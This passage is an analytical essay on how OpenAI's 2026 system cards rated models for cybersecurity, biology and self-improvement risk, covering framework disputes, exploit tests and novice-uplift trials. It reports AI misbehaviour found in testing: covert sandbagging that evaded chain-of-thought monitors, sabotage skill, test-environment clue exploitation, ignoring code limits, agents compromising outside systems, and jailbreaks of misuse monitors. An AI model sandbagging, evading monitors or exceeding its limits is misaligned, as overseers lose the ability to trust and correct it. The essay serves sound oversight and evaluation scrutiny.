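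If OpenAI had not moved the CVE-Bench threshold since December, the threshold must lie between those two scores. Consistency was also the only reason OpenAI gave for keeping GPT-5.2-Codex below High. Based on OpenAI's published reasons, the difference between a model that was not High and one that it treated as High may have been about three successful attempts.

The Cyber Range results show a larger improvement, although OpenAI had also added four scenarios to the test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten of the 11 older scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex and nine for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also passed two of the four new scenarios, one of which earlier models had solved only with hints. Neither earlier Codex model passed any of the four.

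Irregular's *Model Evaluation* was less favorable, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to the GPT-5.2 models. The model scored 86% on network attacks, compared with 68% when Irregular reran its challenges on GPT-5.2-Codex, but did no better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, and Irregular wrote that it consistently failed to "maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages". In describing the Cyber Range, OpenAI wrote that the model "sustains coherent progress through multi-step operations".

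The two organizations used different tests, so both descriptions may be accurate. Such mixed evidence is a good reason for precaution, and OpenAI was following a rule it had announced in November. Its record is weaker in December, when it rated a model with nearly the same scores on two of the three tests "not High" without mentioning any doubt.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used less careful wording than the card's. Fortune (2026) quoted a social media post in which Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In its launch post the same day, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. "Hits" implies that the model had reached the threshold, but OpenAI had not found that it had. OpenAI staff had earlier blurred the same distinction when they said the company had "classified" ChatGPT agent as High.

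### The Midas Project's complaint

Within a week of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply.

The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have skipped the safeguards against misalignment (harmful actions by the model itself) that the framework requires for large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability.

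OpenAI had done a lot of work on misuse, including a monitor that checks conversations and a program that gives vetted security professionals wider access. Testers found six universal jailbreaks for the monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that it did not have to delay the release because of the six. For misalignment, OpenAI reported that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks.

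OpenAI argued that it did not need such a report. In a note in the card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no such ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

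The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in a description of risks, where OpenAI warns that a model with both abilities could get around the company's own monitoring. The neighboring list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" but does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI's reading is possible, since the safeguards are meant to address the risks described beside them. But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to make that claim in a Safeguards Report, rather than use it as a reason not to write one.

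Others read the framework as the Midas Project did. In April 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, without mentioning autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. The article presents the Midas Project's own case, so it is not neutral.

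Even if OpenAI reads the framework correctly, it applied opposite standards of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule High out. It left out misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, although it acknowledged that it lacked "robust evaluations" for this and relied on proxies.

Under a rule-out standard, OpenAI would probably have reached a different conclusion. It wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours, although Irregular's results suggested the opposite.

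Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deception but strong sabotage skills in GPT-5.3-Codex. When instructed to sabotage the training of another model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied mainly on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments of that kind.

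### Whether "treated as High" carries every duty of High

The framework's requirements apply to models that "reach" or "cross" a threshold, and OpenAI had not found that GPT-5.3-Codex had done either. OpenAI could have argued that a precautionary rating creates no duties and that every safeguard it added was voluntary, which would have left it free to choose which High safeguards to apply.

OpenAI did not make this argument in the card or in its reply to Nolan. It wrote in the card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which most readers would take to mean all of them. Its note on the ambiguity refers to models "classified as High", and the note would have been irrelevant if that phrase excluded models that OpenAI only treats as High. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted that treating a model as High brings the same duties as classifying it as High, but it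 has not said so.

The answer has legal consequences because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they comply. The law concerns incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, thresholds far below OpenAI's own bar for severe harm.

SB 53 largely lets the company decide what its framework contains. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. However, the law means that a dispute over OpenAI's wording can involve a possible violation. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

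The law could also discourage precautionary ratings. If treating a model as High commits a company to every High safeguard, with penalties for missing one, the company has a reason to conclude the model is not High. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, on "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky was describing a policy that could have forced Anthropic to slow down, and he did not think the company had given in.

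SB 53 probably adds little to that pressure for now, because its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and Gallagher values OpenAI at $730 billion. A clearer framework would remove most of the problem. OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in a future version, but doing so before releasing the model would have been safer under the law.

OpenAI later published more evidence about misalignment in internal use. For GPT-5.5, released in April, it replayed parts of its staff's real coding sessions in a simulated environment and used a monitor to look for harmful behavior. The model behaved slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking, mostly in minor ways such as ignoring limits on which code it could change. The monitor rated 0.01% of cases at the second-highest severity level and none at the highest. This evidence is more useful than an argument from proxy tests of autonomy because it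 measures what the model tends to do in the setting the framework covers.

### The admission disappears from the introductions

OpenAI said in the introduction to the February card that it had no definitive evidence of High cybersecurity capability. It did not repeat this in the introductions to its next major cards.

| Card (2026) | Cybersecurity rating in the introduction | Doubt about High in the introduction |
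|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb. 5) | Treated as High | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 5) | Has the safeguards for High | No |
| GPT-5.5 (April 23) | None | No |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 5) | Treated as High | No |
| GPT-5.6 (July 9) | Treated as High, not Critical | No |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) moves the doubt to the cybersecurity section. There OpenAI repeats a sentence from February, saying it "cannot be certain" that the model "actually has these capabilities" but cannot rule them out. The introduction states only that this is the first general-purpose model with High cybersecurity safeguards.

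The test results do not clearly justify the more certain wording. GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and the Cyber Range. Irregular's evidence was stronger than before, because GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges and GPT-5.2 had solved only one. However, its average success rate there was only 11%, so it could carry out some long attacks but not reliably.

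By April, OpenAI was more concerned with the next level up, Critical. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it treats the model as High in cybersecurity "but below Critical". OpenAI explained the High rating by pointing to its decisions on the two previous models, without mentioning any doubt. It used the language of ruling out for Critical instead.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a lot of computing power and had it look for exploitable flaws in widely used, well-protected software. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity in any project's standard configuration. This is better evidence for rating GPT-5.5 below Critical than OpenAI had offered for rating earlier models below High, because it tests something close to the first part of the Critical definition. The result still depends on which projects OpenAI chose.

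Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the phrase to its faster and simpler models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the first "Instant" model that OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI then treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both categories, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

OpenAI's summary of GPT-5.6's abilities doesn't establish that the models are High. OpenAI wrote that the two larger versions could find vulnerabilities and "pieces of exploits" but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, and gave this as a reason for rating them below Critical. A model can qualify as High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The inability to complete attacks against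 hardened targets also counts against the first, and finding pieces of exploits falls short of the second.

The models could still meet the definition of High, because the tests may have used better-protected targets than it requires. But judging by this summary alone, the rating remained a precaution, and OpenAI had stopped saying so where most people would read it.

### Biology: "as we did" for the last model

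By November 2025, the introduction no longer included the admission for biology. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was "being treated as High capability on biology", like other recent models, and in the detailed section gave the reason "As we did for GPT-5". Later cards cite a previous model in much the same way. The GPT-5.5 card cites GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose card cites GPT-5.2 Thinking. These references lead back to August 2025, when OpenAI thought GPT-5 was still "on the cusp" and treated it as High mainly to be ready for future updates.

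By then, the biology results had improved enough to support a better argument. OpenAI sometimes reports a refusal-adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct answers to give a cautious upper estimate. In February, it disclosed that it uses this method internally to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. By that measure, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 40% on TroubleshootingBench, above the threshold of 36.4%, and had exceeded the experts' consensus score on the tacit knowledge test. It had also scored higher than the experts on virology troubleshooting.

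ProtocolQA was then the only one of the four recurring tests on which the model still scored below the experts. In February, OpenAI wrote that all models scored below both the median expert and the experts' consensus score on it. In March and April, OpenAI mentioned only the consensus score, possibly because a model had passed the median.

OpenAI continued to cite precedent. It could instead have cited these results and written, as it did with the cybersecurity tests, that it could no longer rule out High because the models had passed most of its thresholds.

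For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added three biology tests with stated thresholds. It had decided in advance to investigate further if a model scored 30% higher than the previous one on general biochemistry, and the score rose by 1.35 percentage points, from 30.97% to 32.32%. In the second test, the model had to pick the one protein in five that binds to a target. OpenAI had set 50% correct as the level of concern, and found that the model had "minimal capability". In the third, the model fell well short of the threshold, which was an 80% win rate against a freely available tool for designing DNA sequences.

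Publishing the thresholds is an improvement, but these tests concern expert work. They provide little evidence about whether a novice could make a known weapon, the ability that defines High. The outside evaluations had the same limitation. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat all its human expert scores on written tests, and worried that the model could help experts with sophisticated planning. CAISI tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts and found no broad increase in that help over a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse requests.

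## August to November 2026: from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold"

On August 7, 2026, four weeks after releasing GPT-5.6 as High but not Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, which was still in development, might be Critical. OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before, based on test results from "the past few days" and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capability. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra "meets" the threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with a system card that confirms the finding.

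OpenAI had also written "cannot rule out" about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but it published that doubt when it released the finished model, and its next cards covered newer models. With Astra, it stated the doubt first, kept testing, and gave an answer 25 days later.

### What the August statement changed inside OpenAI

A finding of Critical would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. The August statement was not such a finding, and OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls.

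The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access, and encryption of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model). OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and alert people who can stop the work. In the September card, OpenAI added that Astra models had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and that staff could use them widely as coding agents only after a period of restricted deployment.

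Other pauses that summer happened because OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

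Four days after that restart, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. A Critical finding triggers a halt, but by then there was little left to halt. OpenAI had told the public on August 7 that the finding was possible, so it seems less likely that it delayed the finding until it was convenient. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have worked on Astra for several more weeks with weaker ones.

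The card also bears on OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project. OpenAI wrote that the framework requires internal safeguards for Astra because of its "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This is consistent with OpenAI's position in February that strong hacking skills trigger these safeguards only when combined with long-range autonomy. Astra had both, so the disagreement did not affect whether it needed the safeguards.

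### ExploitBench and its contamination problem

OpenAI gave no scores on August 7. On September 1, the first example it gave was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the bug, and the developers' fix. It must then turn the bug into an attack. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses ("arbitrary code execution").

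The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks for that flaw. A model that succeeded in half its attempts at every flaw would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring 100%. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because these old flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control. This result would be useful to a real attacker, but it depended on memory.

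Even a clean result on ExploitBench could not have settled whether Astra was Critical. The definition of Critical requires exploits for "zero-days", flaws that the software's developers don't know about, and ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location.

OpenAI then built its own version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. It reported that Astra achieved arbitrary code execution at "much higher" rates than GPT-5.6 Sol, its comparison model from July, while producing far less text. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks. These discoveries are better evidence for a Critical rating than the score, because nobody had pointed Astra to those flaws.

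### Tests on real software

The most relevant evidence came from tests OpenAI's security experts ran with Astra against widely used software that had been hardened (given extra layers of protection). Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access, and up to 64 subagents (agents that share the work). The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research.

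In the browser test, Astra found several zero-days and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. This took 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which it did in another 12 hours.

In the operating system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several zero-days and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user account. An attacker would first need access to such an account, so this result is less alarming than the browser attack, which works when someone opens a file.

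Two other tests filled gaps in this evidence. Attackers often lack the source code that OpenAI supplied, so SRE-Bench measures how well a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source. Given four tries at each of 262 program files, Astra fully solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. Sandbox Bench tested the models against software components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, and Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets while Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

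OpenAI did not publish Irregular's results until it released the card on September 3. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226, or 38%, and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges.

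Astra did much better than Sol on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. It solved nine of the 10 scenarios at least once, while Sol solved six, and its average success rate was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. Astra was still mediocre at avoiding detection, succeeding in 52% of its attempts at challenges that tested this.

### Whether Astra fits the definition of Critical

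A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a goal. OpenAI did not say which condition Astra meets, but its plain-language explanation closely follows the first.

The evidence is strongest on human intervention. The experts' only important contribution was noticing that Astra had attacked the wrong build, which changed the target but didn't tell Astra how to attack it. OpenAI's explanation is also looser than the definition on this point, since it requires only that no person guide "each step".

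OpenAI reported a successful attack on the official release of a hardened browser, whereas Irregular reported none on fully hardened targets. Both reports can be accurate, because they tested different products and may have used different standards for "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra more than a day and dozens of subagents. OpenAI presented both results in the same part of the card without explaining the apparent disagreement.

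"Many" is the hardest word to justify. OpenAI wrote that it ran "several" of the expert-led tests, but it described only two and did not give the number of failures. Irregular's zero-days in phones and databases widen the range of targets, although Irregular did not count those targets as fully hardened. If "many" means a dozen well-protected systems, the published evidence does not support it, and "cannot rule out" would still have been more accurate in September.

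There is less evidence for the second condition. CyScenarioBench comes closest, but OpenAI described no test in which Astra received only a goal and then invented and completed an attack on a hardened network.

I think the finding is reasonable despite these gaps, because the experts tested something very close to the dangerous ability. OpenAI can't do this in biology, where it relies on quizzes about laboratory work. A working exploit is also conclusive evidence that the model can write one. Even a model that succeeds only occasionally can do great damage, because an attacker can reuse an exploit against every unpatched copy of the software.

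In December 2025, OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough. OpenAI did not mention consistency in its September case for rating Astra Critical. Neither the High nor the Critical definition requires consistency, so the September approach is closer to the framework's text.

OpenAI also published no score on any cybersecurity test that would count as Critical. It cited expert assessments in both August and September, but didn't explain which new result moved it from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold". The browser and operating system attacks are the most likely candidates.

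### Biology in the same card: "reaches" and "precautionarily treated"

OpenAI wrote in its ratings summary that it had determined Astra "reaches" the Critical level in cybersecurity "and the High level in the Biological and Chemical category". A reader would conclude that OpenAI had made the same kind of finding in both categories.

The biology section shows that it had not. OpenAI wrote there that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" because it scored above the indicative thresholds on three of the four recurring tests. OpenAI was considering retiring two of those three tests because models may have come to score too high for them to be informative. It also wrote that further laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion".

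The detailed wording improves on earlier cards, which had mostly cited the previous model's rating. OpenAI now gave a reason based on test results and, as Anthropic had done for Claude Opus 4, named the kind of evidence that could change its decision.

The September summary omits all of this. The simplest explanation is careless editing, since the summary uses "reaches" for both categories. The word was accurate for cybersecurity, where a browser attack had been demonstrated, but it presents a precautionary rating for biology as a finding. Two months earlier, in its summary for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had written that it was "treating" the models as High in both categories.

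OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter account of the launch published the same day, lists seven important points about the model's safety, but the biology rating is not among them. People who read only the overview would not learn that OpenAI was treating Astra as High in biology, and those who continued to the summary of ratings would see the stronger version of the rating.

The biology results don't explain the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold." OpenAI attributed the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, which made Astra refuse more questions and so raised its refusal-adjusted scores. SecureBio found that Astra set a record on virology troubleshooting, scored about the same as Sol on human pathogens, and did worse on the most specialized questions.

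### Four provisional tests for Critical biology

To be rated Critical in biology, a model must help experts create highly dangerous new threats or do the whole job itself. OpenAI believes the obstacles include thinking of new threats and designing new pathogens. It gave Astra four tests of biological design. Three were new and used unpublished laboratory results, so a model can't have read the answers.

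OpenAI ran these tests partly on a helpful-only version of Astra, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Where OpenAI reported two scores, the table gives the better one.

| Test | What the model has to predict | Provisional threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsids | How efficiently altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy package their DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 | How single mutations affect the function of a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
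| Coronavirus cell entry | How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of 35 mammal proteins | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Which mutations will appear next as viruses of bacteria and small rings of DNA evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

The scores use different scales. The AAV score measures how well the model ranks 1,100 variants after seeing 5,000 others, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, so Astra was about three-quarters of the way from that baseline to the threshold. The SHP2 score is the share of the variation in laboratory results that the predictions explain. The coronavirus score combines several measures.

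In the evolution test, the model assigns a probability to every possible mutation. Its score is a negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave a low probability to the mutations that occurred. Astra clearly failed, scoring 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at the threshold would have given the actual mutations about 24 times (e^3.18) as much probability as Astra did.

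OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical". The argument is strongest if the tests are easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails them, the two conditions Righetti proposed in 2024. OpenAI addressed the first condition by arguing that the SHP2 task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably can't do the harder job. Astra also clearly failed three of the four tests, and on AAV it did no better than Sol, which had scored 0.529.

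The thresholds are less firmly established than the scores. OpenAI called all four thresholds preliminary and wrote that setting one for the three new tests "is difficult". It based the thresholds for those three tests on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a statistical baseline for the evolution test. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

Such thresholds can change, as OpenAI's did for two older tests. The GPT-5.5 card gives thresholds of 50% for the protein-binding test and 80% for the DNA design test. The Astra card, which reports these tests for the last time, gives the past thresholds as 30% and 90%. Astra scored 0% and 11.27%, below both sets of thresholds, so neither change affected the rating.

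OpenAI retired the protein test partly because some versions of the model found a clue that only one of the five candidates was correct, which OpenAI had not told them. The clue was a variable in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. The DNA test graded each design with another AI model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

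The four current tests also leave out much of the Critical definition. They measure prediction and design, but not whether a model can think of a new threat or complete a project in an automated laboratory. Astra improved on some tasks closer to these abilities. In one of SecureBio's tests, models rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, and Sol reached 69%. The four scores therefore don't show that Astra's usefulness to experts had stopped growing.

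### Low scores from a model that can hide its abilities

Another result in the September card makes low scores harder to interpret. OpenAI tested whether Astra could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. When told to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%.

OpenAI then also told the models to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none from either model, even though it had access to both the answers and the reasoning. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

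This shows what Astra can do when told to. It isn't evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests, where it had no such instruction. But OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is not Critical in biology assumes that the model was trying, since a model can deliberately score low on a protein test. The finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity doesn't depend on that assumption, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser.

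### GPT-6.2: "meets" in all three categories

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI determined that both models "meet" the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. It also determined that Astra, but not Sol, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

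| Category | GPT-5.6 (July), summary | GPT-6 Astra (September), summary | GPT-6 Astra, detailed section | GPT-6.2 Astra (November), summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Treated as High | Reaches Critical | Meets Critical | Meets Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | Treated as High | Reaches High | Treated as High as a precaution | Meets High |
| AI self-improvement | Does not reach High | Does not reach High | Below the threshold on research debugging | Meets High |

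Like the September summary, the November summary uses the same verb for biology as for cybersecurity, though the evidence for the two is very different. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had watched a model in this series break into hardened software. In biology, "meets" implies that the model meaningfully helps novices create known threats, which no score on a troubleshooting test can establish. In September, OpenAI had named laboratory studies as the evidence that might change its conclusion.

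The new test results don't justify stronger wording either. Mowshowitz noted that results on the tests for High had "regressed slightly". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model did somewhat better on virology and human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialized questions.

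SecureBio considered its finding about safeguards more important. It tested an early version of the model without the separate filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous biology content. This version refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all such requests in the same setup. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although its advice might also have worked for the dangerous sequence.

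After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, as versions with the full set of safeguards always had. OpenAI commits to working safeguards whether it says a model "meets" the High threshold or is "treated as" High, so a failure like this matters more in practice than which phrase it uses.

### New evidence on Critical biology

For GPT-6.2, OpenAI began to examine the parts of the Critical definition that its September tests had not covered. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new assessments. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another grades the model on inventing methods in computational biology, with separate marks for accuracy and novelty.

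A third assessment, by Sequitur Research, comes closer to testing the clause about completing a whole engineering cycle. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a job that would take weeks in a real one. It planned the experiment, operated instruments, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the results, without guidance once it had started. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for this test. It therefore can't use the result as it used the four September scores, which led it to conclude "not Critical" because they were below a threshold.

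OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to use a version of the model without biology safeguards to look for new biological threats. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is direct evidence about thinking up new threats, which OpenAI had named as an obstacle but left out of its September tests.

But the setup doesn't fit the Critical definition well. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone who lacks specialized knowledge and is looking for dangerous ideas. The Critical definition is about helping experts, who would ask better questions and recognize a promising answer. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the details, because publishing them could be dangerous, but this leaves outsiders with only the experts' overall verdict.

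Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but added, "I am not so confident that they don't". He worried that the model might recognize tests and deliberately underperform. This concern applies more to GPT-6.2 Astra than to its predecessor. By his account of the card, Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

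He also wrote that he would be more worried if the models were not already Critical in cybersecurity, presumably because OpenAI was already applying its strictest controls. Those controls make theft of the model and unauthorized actions by it less likely. They do less to stop a biologist from misusing it, because preventing that depends on refusals and filters specific to biology.

### AI self-improvement: High without a public period of precaution

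Under the framework, a model rates High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers roughly as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. In September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra did not reach this level. Its main published evidence was a test using 41 bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), below OpenAI's indicative threshold.

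Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI cautioned that this did not show that Astra could design and run training on the scale of OpenAI's largest models.

Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold. OpenAI went from "does not reach" to "meets" between these two releases, without first treating a released model as High on a precautionary basis. In biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, it had spent months describing models as close to High or treating them as High without finding that they met the threshold.

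Part of the reason may be that OpenAI can observe this ability more easily than the others. The people the model is supposed to help work at the company, so OpenAI can see how much of their work the model does. It doesn't have to guess how a novice with dangerous intentions would behave.

The rating also added little work for OpenAI, because it requires only security controls, which the company had already strengthened for Astra in August. OpenAI therefore had less to lose by writing "meets" without a qualifier than it would have had a year earlier.

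Mowshowitz had expected the result and gave OpenAI "kudos" for "admitting this rather than dodging". OpenAI responded by increasing its monitoring and checking the model's alignment, which he called "not nothing" but did not expect to be enough "if it mattered most". OpenAI's claim covered only models it deploys "externally", so a model it used only inside the company could have met the threshold earlier.

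## Trials with novices, and what they say about the threshold

The High threshold in biology is about what people can do with a model's help, but most of the evidence in OpenAI's system cards comes from questions that a model answers alone. Since December 2025, researchers have published three trials that test this kind of help more directly. In each, they gave tasks to people with little laboratory experience and compared those who had AI models with those who had only the internet. Two of the trials took place in real laboratories.

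### Why a model that beats experts may not help a novice

In a troubleshooting question, an expert has already noticed that an experiment failed, picked out the relevant details and described them in technical language, so the model only has to explain what went wrong. A laboratory trial with novices tests whether the whole process works, because the novice has to do those first steps without training, then judge whether the model's answer is right and carry it out by hand.

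Suppose a novice with a search engine plans an experiment correctly 40% of the time and carries out a correct plan 10% of the time (both numbers are invented). The novice succeeds 4% of the time. A model that raises the planning rate to 80% doubles the chance of success, but only to 8%. Researchers would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A model could therefore improve from mediocre to better than most experts at planning, and a trial of ordinary size would probably not detect the effect on novices' success.

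OpenAI has acknowledged a related weakness in tests of laboratory knowledge. It explained that tests built from the charts in published papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. These tasks are more realistic, but they still test a model without a novice.

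### Active Site's trial with 153 novices

The largest laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Luca Righetti, who had criticized OpenAI's tests in 2024, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

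Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with all known AI tools blocked. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

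The trial matches the conditions in OpenAI's threshold unusually well. The participants were close to OpenAI's idea of a novice with basic relevant training. Blocking AI tools left the comparison group with resources similar to those available in 2021, OpenAI's baseline. The companies' filters for dangerous content were switched off, as the threshold requires.

Participants could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The OpenAI models included o3 and o4-mini, which the company had rated below High, and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, which it was treating as High. The trial therefore included models from before and after OpenAI began giving precautionary High ratings, although it can't separate their effects.

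The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

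The evidence that AI helped was stronger on individual tasks. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A difference that large in AI's favor would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant, though one such result is less surprising because Hong and colleagues compared several tasks. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

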